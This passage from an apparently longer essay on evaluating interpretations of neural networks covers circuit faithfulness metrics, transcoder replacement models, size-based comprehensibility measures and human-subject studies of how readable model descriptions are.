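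1. They chose a score, the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, and the logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The intact model averaged 3.56.
2. They ran the model on similar sentences with three unrelated names and averaged each head's output at each position, keeping sentences with different templates apart. These averages retain the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name appears twice.
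3. They ran the model on the original sentences and overwrote the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.
4. They averaged the score again and compared it with the intact model's.

The circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of 3.56.

They left the model's MLPs intact. These blocks of ordinary units alternate with the attention layers, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with every MLP, so it is evidence about which heads matter but not about what the MLPs do.

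A removal test still compares outputs, but it provides evidence about the mechanism because it alters the model's internals. In research on circuits, "faithfulness" usually means the score on such a test. This is narrower than internal faithfulness, since a researcher could pick the right components and still misdescribe what they do.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. A circuit without these backup heads could do well on the test and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore defined three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, C∖K the circuit without the components in K, and F(S) the average score when only the components in S keep working.

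- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. Minimality requires every component of the circuit to affect its behavior, at least after some other components have been removed.

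Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that has two identical paths, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose the paths are P1 and P2, the model also has an idle component Z, and the score is 4 if at least one path works and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Minimality score of the least useful component |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P1} | 0 | 4 | 4 |
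| {P1, P2} | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| {P1, P2, Z} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. {P1} is incomplete because removing P1 leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still has P2 and scores 4. {P1, P2} passes every test. Removing only P1 from it changes nothing because P2 takes over, but P1 becomes essential once P2 is gone, which is why the definition of minimality allows other components to be removed first. The largest circuit isn't minimal because it includes Z, which makes no difference whatever else is removed.

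Real circuits have too many subsets to check them all, about 67 million for 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. A search that built up the worst subset one component at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score, but they could not interpret most of the sets it found. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have been chosen on faithfulness alone, even though tests on random subsets easily showed it was incomplete. Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test by changing the score by at least 1% of the original, which is a low threshold.

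The criteria also do not single out one circuit when components cancel. *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, another LessWrong post, points out that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, and that a circuit meeting all three criteria may contain a smaller one that also meets them. A model with three components shows both. Suppose p adds 4 to the score, a adds 1 and b subtracts 1, for a total of 4. The circuit {p, a} scores 5, so it is incomplete, but dropping a leaves {p}, which is faithful, complete and minimal. The larger circuit {p, a, b} also meets all three criteria. Some heads in GPT-2 small do partly cancel each other's effects on this task.

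Later work often uses ratios instead of gaps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures both criteria from the level at which everything is disabled, written F(∅):

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness figures are better. In the two-path model, {P1} scores 1 on both. This version of completeness takes less compute because it removes the whole circuit once instead of trying every subset, but it would miss some of the failures that Wang and colleagues' search found. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a closely related measure called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as disabling everything. Both papers use the extra measure because a high faithfulness score does not show how much the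 intact model depends on the circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes such cases by sorting the ways components combine into OR, AND and ADDER gates. The sorting helps explain why the direction of a test matters. A researcher can disable one path in a working model, or start from a disabled model and restore one path. With two paths and a full score of 4, the results are:

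| Gate | Score after disabling one path | Score after restoring one path |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either path is enough) | 4 | 4 |
| AND (both paths are necessary) | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER (the paths add up) | 2 | 2 |

Disabling one path at a time would make both paths of an OR gate appear unimportant, and restoring one at a time would do the same for an AND gate.

### How far the scores depend on the test

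*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that every removal test requires, such as whether to disable whole components or single connections between them, and what to replace the missing values with. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

They then retested the 26-head circuit. Disabling connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling, which replaces outputs with those from another sentence, gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Disabling heads at every position in the text, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Disabling connections while sparing those positions, the combination that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median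 score well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The 100% figure hides the fact that the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the model's own score was close to zero. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

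Some of these choices help determine the question being asked. One is the choice of what replaces the missing values, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. The transformer reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Resampling replaces the connection's value with one from another input, which contains the same position, so nothing changes and the circuit need not include the connection. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. An earlier study graded three automatic methods that relied on resampling against the circuit that is correct for zeros, and all three appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when graded against the circuit that is correct for resampling.

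For the task with names, using zeros therefore tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while using averages tests for one that chooses between the names. A researcher can reasonably want either. The order of the arithmetic and the number of sentences averaged also affect the result, but these effects are harder to defend because neither choice corresponds to a question about the model.

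Newer studies tend to report several versions of the test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses averages for its main results and repeats them with zeros. In a Llama model with about three billion parameters, one comparison set of heads preserved much of the accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a high score with zeros can come from redundancy or from removing heads that interfere with the task.

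*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin in favor of the correct answer, but this percentage depends on which margin counts as 0%. With resampling, on prompts that use symbols as labels, the circuit's margin is 0.28 below the intact model's 0.55, so the circuit keeps about half if a margin of zero counts as 0%. Disabling all the heads lowers the margin by 0.69, and the circuit keeps 59% if that lower margin counts as 0%. The reported interval for the 0.28 drop runs from 0.09 to 0.50, so the uncertainty is larger than the difference between the two calculations.

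A larger circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model with both resampling and averages. Under the original definition, a percentage above 100 counts as a gap, just as one below 100 does. The higher score probably means that some of the disabled heads reduce performance on the task, in which case a full account of the model would have to include them.

Several of these studies also compare a circuit with random sets of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections. Beating random sets is a useful but low minimum standard. In the study of in-context learning, disabling a random set of about 79 heads lowered the margin by 0.65, almost as much as disabling every head.

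The choice of test sentences matters here too, as it does for output fidelity. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits from one variant of the name task on other variants. One circuit, found on sentences with added filler, scored 0.18 on those sentences, 0.33 on plain sentences with two names and −0.18 on those with three. The circuits in this comparison kept only 5% of the model's connections and scored poorly even on their own variant, so the changes of sign are weaker evidence than they would be for circuits that worked well.

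### The agreement of replacement models

A circuit made of attention heads is hard to read in detail because each head does many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reads a model's activations and predicts the outputs of its MLPs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model whose features people can label and trace.

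For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excludes the easy cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

The transcoder's predictions of the MLP outputs had a normalized error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. An error of 11.5% can lead to only 50% agreement because errors accumulate across layers. Each layer of the replacement model works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and the transcoder was never trained on such inputs.

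To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The local model then matches every activation and output of the original exactly. Even a useless transcoder would achieve this match, because the constants correct all its errors, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through the features to the prompt rather than to a correction. In one example, this share was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each layer had its own separate transcoder.

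Published agreement figures now vary widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% for full replacement, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The 2026 paper used its own task prompts, so the two figures are not comparable, and the higher one need not reflect a better transcoder. The paper also found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, and concludes that agreement this high rules out the transcoder as the reason. By the four-premise argument, however, the substitute could reach the same outputs without the circuit that the original uses, so agreement makes a faulty transcoder less likely but cannot exclude it.

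The result also depends on how much of the model the transcoder replaces. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that an image model stays close to its original performance when transcoders replace only late layers, but performs worse when they replace all layers at every position in the image.

### Comparing the insides directly

Olah built a toy case in which a transcoder gets the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The original model computes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input pattern, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature, absent from the original model, that responds specifically to that pattern and produces the answer for it.

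The original and the transcoder respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original's first output rises to 1.1 and the others stay the same, whereas the transcoder's memorized feature raises all three outputs. Olah therefore trained the transcoder to match the original's responses to small changes as well as its outputs. The memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly inaccurate. He presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where many features share the same units. The ICML 2026 paper on cross-layer transcoders shows in a toy model that a surrogate with high fidelity can also omit a feature the model relies on.

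For real models, Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism by changing features and watching the effects in the original model. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give 92. The interventions clearly reached the part of the model that handles the last digit, but the description of the mechanism does not predict that part's behavior exactly.

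They also disabled every feature in turn across 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence that the traced graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same small change inside the local replacement model and the original, and compared the results one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees between the two effects, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have a normalized squared error of exactly 0.4, so the replacement model seems to get the size of the effect about right and its direction roughly right at this distance. The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers, and the size becomes especially unreliable.

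The correlation of 0.72 may somewhat overstate how well the graph captures the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention patterns held fixed, their method of intervention nearly guarantees that one feature's direct effect on another will match the graph's prediction. The real test is whether the knock-on effects match too. In their case studies, they also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

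Their graphs leave out what determines where the model attends. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for Haiku links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In the graph for an obfuscated malware request, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were corrections, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

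*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports output and internal measures separately. Its adapters describe what changed inside a language model during further training for reasoning. As a baseline, the original model's next-token predictions match the reasoning model's 60.8% of the time. Adding adapters raises this to between 86.4% and 90.8%, depending on how many features are active. Retraining the MLPs directly, which the paper treats as the practical ceiling, gives 91.5%.

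The internal measures include the error in the activations at each layer and a partial replacement test, in which adapter layers replace some of the target model's layers. The resulting mixture should still work if each adapter layer does the same job as the layer it replaces, but should break if later adapter layers only compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones. The adapters did better than the alternatives on both measures. Without the bridging loss, one of the training terms, the activation error remained low, but the mixtures' outputs moved much further from the target model's. A small activation error therefore doesn't show that each layer of a substitute can stand in for the original.

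## Comprehensibility measured by the size of the description

A description can closely match a model's internal workings and outputs and still be unreadable. A full list of the network's weights is the extreme case. Comprehensibility is harder to measure than fidelity because it depends on the reader as well as the description, so researchers usually measure the description's size instead.

Craven takes his ideal from the "comprehensibility postulate" that Ryszard Michalski, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 1983. Under this postulate, which hardly mentions size, programs that learn from examples should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce. Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that translates directly into natural language, and the description should tie quantitative and qualitative concepts together.

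To score a tree against this postulate, someone would have to judge how closely it resembles an expert's own description. Craven instead assumes that, other things being equal, the simpler of two descriptions in the same language is easier to understand. He cites psychological research in support, but by his account it found that people prefer simple concepts, which is not quite the same as understanding them better.

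Comparing the comprehensibility of descriptions by their size requires that they be in the same language and that other things be equal. A rule set and a table of weights are in different languages, so their lengths are not comparable. Other things are not equal if one tree tests cholesterol and another tests a quantity the reader has never heard of.

### The usual counts

Researchers commonly count one or more of the following:

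- rules in a rule set;
- conditions, either per rule or in total;
- internal nodes in a tree (leaves do not count);
- depth, the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf;
- feature references.

Craven measures size by counting internal nodes and feature references. The small network from the first section shows how the counts can differ. The two m-of-n rules, the five conjunctive rules and a tree with one feature per test all describe it exactly. The tree tests x1 and then x2, and outputs "yes" as soon as either is "yes". Otherwise it tests x3 and x4, and then tests x5 only if those two differ. The tests on x4 and x5 each appear on two branches, so the tree has seven internal nodes.

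| Description | Rules or internal nodes | Feature references |
|---|---|---|
| Two m-of-n rules | 2 | 5 |
| Five conjunctive rules | 5 | 8 |
| Single-feature tree | 7 | 7 |

The m-of-n rules are the shortest in both columns. The conjunctive rules are shorter than the tree in the first column but longer in the second.

The table doesn't show which of the three is easiest to read, because that depends on what the reader wants to do. "x1 or x2, or at least two of the other three" is probably the easiest summary of the whole function. The tree is convenient for classifying a single case. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, a case passes through only 2.1 of the tree's seven nodes on average, and never more than five. The conjunctive rules are good for justifying a "yes", because one rule is enough, but to confirm a "no" the reader has to check that all five fail.

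If a test may list a condition twice, the description can be shortened further to 2-of-{x1, x1, x2, x2, x3, x4, x5}, a single rule with seven references that is correct on every input. It is also the closest of the four to how the original network works, since it puts all five inputs into one sum and gives x1 and x2 more weight. But a reader would have to work out why x1 appears twice, so this description may well be the hardest to follow even though it has the fewest rules.

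### Tree sizes in six problems

Craven compared Trepan's trees with those of two algorithms that learn directly from the training data. C4.5 is a standard tree learner that tests one feature at a time, so its trees have equal numbers of nodes and references. ID2-of-3+ is his improved version of an earlier learner that uses m-of-n tests, as Trepan does. The averages were:

| Problem | C4.5: nodes and references | ID2-of-3+: nodes | ID2-of-3+: references | Trepan: nodes | Trepan: references |
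|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 63.3 | 344.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 37.2 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words | 87.8 | 137.0 | 258.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 7.0 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | – | – | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Party of members of Congress | 11.2 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

The dashes replace two figures that cannot both be right. For telephone faults, the thesis gives ID2-of-3+ 215.0 nodes and 109.9 feature references, but every node refers to at least one feature, so there cannot be fewer references than nodes.

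The choice between counting nodes and counting feature references matters most for promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. On this problem, Trepan's trees have 11.7 nodes against 7.0 for C4.5's, but 15 times as many feature references. For heart disease, Trepan's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's but more feature references.

Craven concludes that Trepan's trees are "generally as comprehensible" as those of the conventional learners. Judged by node count, this conclusion is fair or even modest. Trepan's trees are smaller than C4.5's on four of the six problems and almost the same size on another. The geometric mean of the six ratios of Trepan's node count to C4.5's is 0.42.

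The same average for feature references is 1.6, so Trepan's trees are larger by that count. Each learner has the smaller trees in three of the six problems. Most of the excess comes from the promoter trees, and without them the average is 1.02. When size is measured by references, the claim roughly holds for the other five problems taken together but clearly fails for promoters.

The comparison with C4.5 also fits its premise poorly, since trees with m-of-n tests and trees with single-feature tests are arguably in different languages. ID2-of-3+ is the fairer comparison. Over the five problems with usable figures, Trepan's trees average 0.50 times as many nodes and 0.72 times as many references as ID2-of-3+'s trees. Trepan's trees still have more references for promoters and for members of Congress, but this comparison supports Craven's conclusion better than the one with C4.5 does.

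Some of the difference comes from settings. Trepan could not grow a tree beyond 31 nodes, whereas the other learners had no cap and chose how much to prune by predictive accuracy. Craven says that the cap was too low for word stress, so it partly explains the small trees there. The cap does not explain the protein-coding trees, which averaged only nine nodes.

For the exchange-rate network, Trepan's tree is much smaller than those from C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, whether size is measured in nodes or references. Trepan's tree has 5 nodes and 14 references, C4.5's smallest tree has 53 of each, and the ID2-of-3+ trees have at least 78 nodes and 303 references.

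Another of Craven's experiments shows that a change can improve one count while worsening the other. ID2-of-3+ normally uses a statistical test to decide when to stop adding conditions to an m-of-n test. Without this check, the word-stress trees shrank from 137 nodes to 66, but their feature references rose from 258 to about 630. Counting only nodes would have shown a large gain in comprehensibility, even though the complexity had moved from the structure of the tree into the individual tests.

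### What the trees look like

Craven prints trees he considers typical in size. His promoter tree has 12 nodes and 68 references, and its first test is whether at least four of ten conditions hold. Each condition requires a particular DNA base at a particular position, and all the positions are 31 to 36 or 8 to 14 bases before the point where copying starts.

Bacterial promoters usually contain two characteristic short sequences at about these positions, so a molecular biologist could read the ten conditions as two familiar chunks, in Michalski's sense. Most other readers would see ten separate items. A later test in the same tree requires five of eighteen conditions scattered over about fifty positions, and even a biologist might struggle to group those.

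The protein-coding tree has only two nodes, but they contain 41 references. It classifies a stretch of DNA by which codons (three-letter words) it contains. To count as coding, the stretch must meet at least 11 of the 13 conditions in the first test and fewer than 14 of the 28 in the second. The m-of-n form saves space, since the 14-of-28 test would take about 40 million lines as conjunctive rules. A reader could apply this test by checking the 28 conditions, but would find it hard to say what the test means. Half of the conditions require a codon to be absent, and meeting 14 or more rules out coding, so the reader also has to keep track of double negatives.

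Three of the 13 conditions in the first test each require the absence of one stop codon (taa, tag or tga), which marks the end of a protein. A biologist would probably write "no stop codon" as one condition and give it special weight. The tree gives each of the three the same weight as any other condition, and a sequence with two different stop codons can still pass the test. Merging the three would shorten the tree but change the function it describes, and the tree might then match the network less well.

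These two trees are also much smaller than the averages in the table, 105.5 references for promoters and 9.0 nodes for protein-coding DNA. Sizes evidently vary a good deal between training sets, so a difference of a few nodes between averages is not very meaningful.

### Objections to size as the only criterion

In *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), the computer scientist Alex Freitas argued against using size as the only criterion for comprehensibility. One of his objections is that size is a syntactic measure and doesn't capture what the description means to its user.

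The first test in the heart-disease tree classifies a patient as "okay" if at least four of ten findings hold, and one of the ten is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl. High blood sugar is a risk factor for heart disease, so a doctor would expect it to count against that classification. Reversing the condition would not change the tree's size, measured in nodes and references.

This example also raises a difficulty for Michalski's postulate. The tree would score poorly under the postulate because it does not resemble what an expert would write. But the doctor understands the condition and merely disagrees with it. If the network does treat high blood sugar as a good sign, anyone vetting the network needs to see that condition. Resemblance to expert opinion is a reasonable goal for a model learned from data, but an extracted description should resemble expert opinion only as far as the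 target model does.

Size also does not measure whether the features are intelligible. The exchange-rate tree is short, but it tests quantities that Craven's glossary describes only in phrases such as "a function of Deutsche Mark futures". Without the formulas, even a currency trader could not tell what a value above −1.38 implies.

Freitas also objects that a description can be too small. Experts may distrust a very simple model of a problem they know to be complex, such as diagnosing a disease. This objection seems to be more about acceptance than understanding, since people can understand a rule and still think it leaves too much out. It is still a strong reason not to choose descriptions by size alone. The shortest possible description of any classifier refers to no features and gives the same answer for every case.

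According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), several surveys have found that simple complexity measures correspond poorly to how comprehensible people find classification trees.

### Where size is still useful

Size is easy to measure, and two people who follow the same counting convention will get the same figure, but the convention needs to be stated. Craven reports 14 feature references for his elevator tree, which is correct if a condition that lists six possible positions of the car counts as six references, but the total is 9 if it counts as one.

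A computer can also measure size while building a description. Piltaver and colleagues note that most algorithms for learning comprehensible classifiers use size to guide their search. A program that compares thousands of candidates cannot ask a person about each one. BBP, another of Craven's algorithms, builds a small network by adding one feature or combination of features at a time. It divides each candidate's correlation with the correct answers by the number of features it contains. A pair of features therefore has to correlate more than twice as strongly as the best single feature to be chosen ahead of it. The factor of two is a guess about how much harder a pair is to understand, made because the program needs some such figure.

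Size is most convincing as a measure of comprehensibility when two descriptions compute the same function in the same language. Suppose the single-feature tree for the small network tested x3, x4 and x5 before x1 and x2. It would give the same answers, but hardly anyone would prefer it, because it would have 11 nodes instead of 7 and take an average of 3.25 tests per case instead of 2.1.

Craven suggests automating this kind of improvement with a program that rewrites extracted trees without changing their answers and keeps the syntactically simpler versions. One rewriting step he proposes is expanding m-of-n tests. Expanding 2-of-{x3, x4, x5} into conjunctive rules raises the number of feature references from three to six, so a program that minimized references would accept this step only if it allowed a larger reduction later. Craven presumably includes it because some readers may find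 the expanded form easier.

Comparisons of size between languages are much less reliable. On a problem of recognizing boundaries within genes, BBP's models used 56 of the 60 features on average, and ordinary multi-layer networks used all 60. The two are almost equally complex by that count, but BBP's models had 189 weights and the networks had 2,934. Craven adds that a single weight is usually harder to interpret in a multi-layer network, so even equal numbers of weights would not make the two equally readable. The same problem affects counts of a circuit's components. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small has fewer parts than the protein-coding tree has feature references, but each reference is to one codon, while each head does many unrelated things.

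## Comprehensibility tested on readers

Instead of counting the parts of a description, researchers can give it to people and see what they can do with it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, model their test on school reading tests, in which a child studies a passage and then answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a description P for a group of people S as follows:

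People from a group S study P briefly and then, without seeing it again, use it to classify new cases drawn at random. Their mean accuracy is the comprehensibility of P to S, written C(S, P).

The score depends on the readers as well as the description. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computing students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in the logic-programming language Prolog, correctly answered every question about four short Prolog programs. Students at the University of Osnabrück, who had less experience with Prolog, made more mistakes on the same programs.

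### What a reader can do with a description

Classifying new cases is only one possible test. Take the two rules for the small network, which give "yes" if 1-of-{x1, x2} or 2-of-{x3, x4, x5} holds. A researcher could ask a reader to do any of the following:

- Predict an output. If only x3 and x4 are "yes", the answer is "yes".
- Find a change that would alter the output. Switching x3 to "no" does so, but switching x5 to "yes" does not.
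- Find an error. If x5 records which hospital ward the patient is in, a careful reader should object to the second rule.
- Apply the rules unaided, after the researcher has taken them away.

Liking a description and believing it both affect whether people will use a model, but neither is evidence that they understand it. Someone may find a rule set pleasant to read and still misapply it, and a person can accept every answer a model gives without any description of the model.

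The researcher also has to decide whether to mark readers' answers against the description or the network. Only marking against the description measures comprehension alone. A reader who correctly applies "x1 or x2" to all 32 input combinations scores 100% against the description but 87.5% against the network, because the description's fidelity is 87.5%.

### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these formats by having people solve problems with them. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people did significantly better with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. They answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence, and afterwards voted tables the easiest to use.

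Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared decision lists with decision sets. In a decision list, a rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, whereas in a decision set each rule applies independently. With decision sets, people answered questions about the model's decisions faster and more accurately, and when they had to describe a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate and wrote less. Counting the rules does not capture this difference, because a reader of the fifth rule in a list has to keep the first four in mind.

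### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used one format, the decision set, and varied its complexity. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants answered three kinds of question: what the rules recommend for a particular alien (simulation), whether a proposed recommendation fits the rules (verification), and whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual).

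There were six experiments, one for each of three kinds of complexity in each setting. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes over a single question. The estimated effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer were:

| Change to the rule set | Medical setting | Food setting |
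|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts have a statistically significant effect in both settings, while repetition has no significant effect in either. The effects of length are significant in only one setting. Lage and colleagues write that this is the food setting, but their p-values suggest it is the medical one.

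Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Part of this gap probably comes from the experiments' design, because readers could skip lines that did not apply, but every question in the concept experiments required them to work through all the concepts. A concept they could ignore would presumably add less time.

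Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the combination it stood for was written out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

The kind of question affected response time more than the length of the rule set did. In the length experiments, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, whereas going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. People also got counterfactual questions wrong more often. A description that works well for predicting outputs may therefore work less well for finding out what would change them.

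None of the kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The experiments support using size as a rough guide to reading time within one format, provided that new concepts are weighted much more heavily than lines, but they don't show that people make more mistakes with longer rule sets.

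Participants mostly rated questions as more difficult when they took longer to answer them. Lage and colleagues note that faster work also earned a higher rate of pay, so people may have disliked the slow questions for that reason.

### Short programs and familiar ideas

In their first main experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested 78 students on four Prolog programs that define family relations, each written both with and without a helper rule for "parent". Students answered seven questions about each program with the program in view, so the scores measure how well they used it rather than how well they remembered it, despite the wording of the definition of comprehensibility.

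Muggleton and colleagues measure the size of a program by counting every mention of a relation or a variable. Applying this count to the programs they print, and averaging their results over all 78 students, gives:

| Relation | Size without helper | Size with helper | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
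| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

Students did best on great-grandparent, which had by far the longest program, and worst on ancestor, which had a fairly short one. The ancestor program is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, since it defines someone's ancestors as their parents and the parents of their ancestors. Program length does not reflect this difficulty. The order of the programs may also explain some of the pattern. Every student saw them in the order of the table, so they had practiced on two similar programs before great-grandparent and may have been tired by the time they reached ancestor.

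The two versions of the great-grandparent program are a fairer test of whether size affects comprehension, because they compute the same function in the same language. The helper rule cuts the program's size by three quarters, but the shorter version had only a marginally significant advantage (p = 0.09), and only when the relations had meaningless names and students did not have to name the program first. Average scores were above 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

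Students who recognized the idea behind a program scored much higher. Those who correctly named the ancestor relation averaged 5.75, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Stronger students may be better at both naming and answering, and asking students to name a program before they answered did not raise their scores. The result still suggests why Lage and colleagues found new concepts so hard on readers. Readers already know "parent" as a single idea, but they have to learn a made-up combination of an alien's symptoms.

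A second experiment compared rules with the examples behind them. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictional chemistry and gave 22 students a set of examples. Only one worked out the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after seeing rules that a learning program had found. Some of this gain could come from practice. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first working through the examples, averaged 4.33, so the difference between 1.76 and 4.33 is a better estimate of how much the rules helped. Counting the conditions in a description does not measure whether it gives people anything they could not get from the data.

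### Noticing a model's mistakes

Someone who vets a model needs to find its faults, which may be harder than predicting its outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied both tasks in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Its predictions were nearly always the same across conditions, so differences in participants' behavior come from how the model was presented.

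As expected, people were best at guessing the model's prediction when it had two features and visible weights. They were worst when it had eight features and visible weights, even worse than when the weights were hidden. Size was therefore a good guide to how well people could predict the output of a model whose weights they could see.

The test of error detection used an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 participants, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The number of features in the model made little difference.

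Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. Participants had just written down their guess of the model's prediction, and those who understood the model well would have written too high a figure and might have stuck to it. Alternatively, the displayed weights may have distracted participants from the apartment's strange layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and showing the weights then made no significant difference. In the fourth, 800 people were not asked to guess the model's prediction, and showing the weights again led to worse corrections, so the first explanation cannot account for the whole effect. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the price more, and the effect of showing the weights was no longer significant. This fits the distraction explanation well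 for one of the two odd apartments. For the more extreme one, p was 0.10, so a smaller effect may have remained.

The experiments also measured how far people followed the model. In the third, the measure was weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

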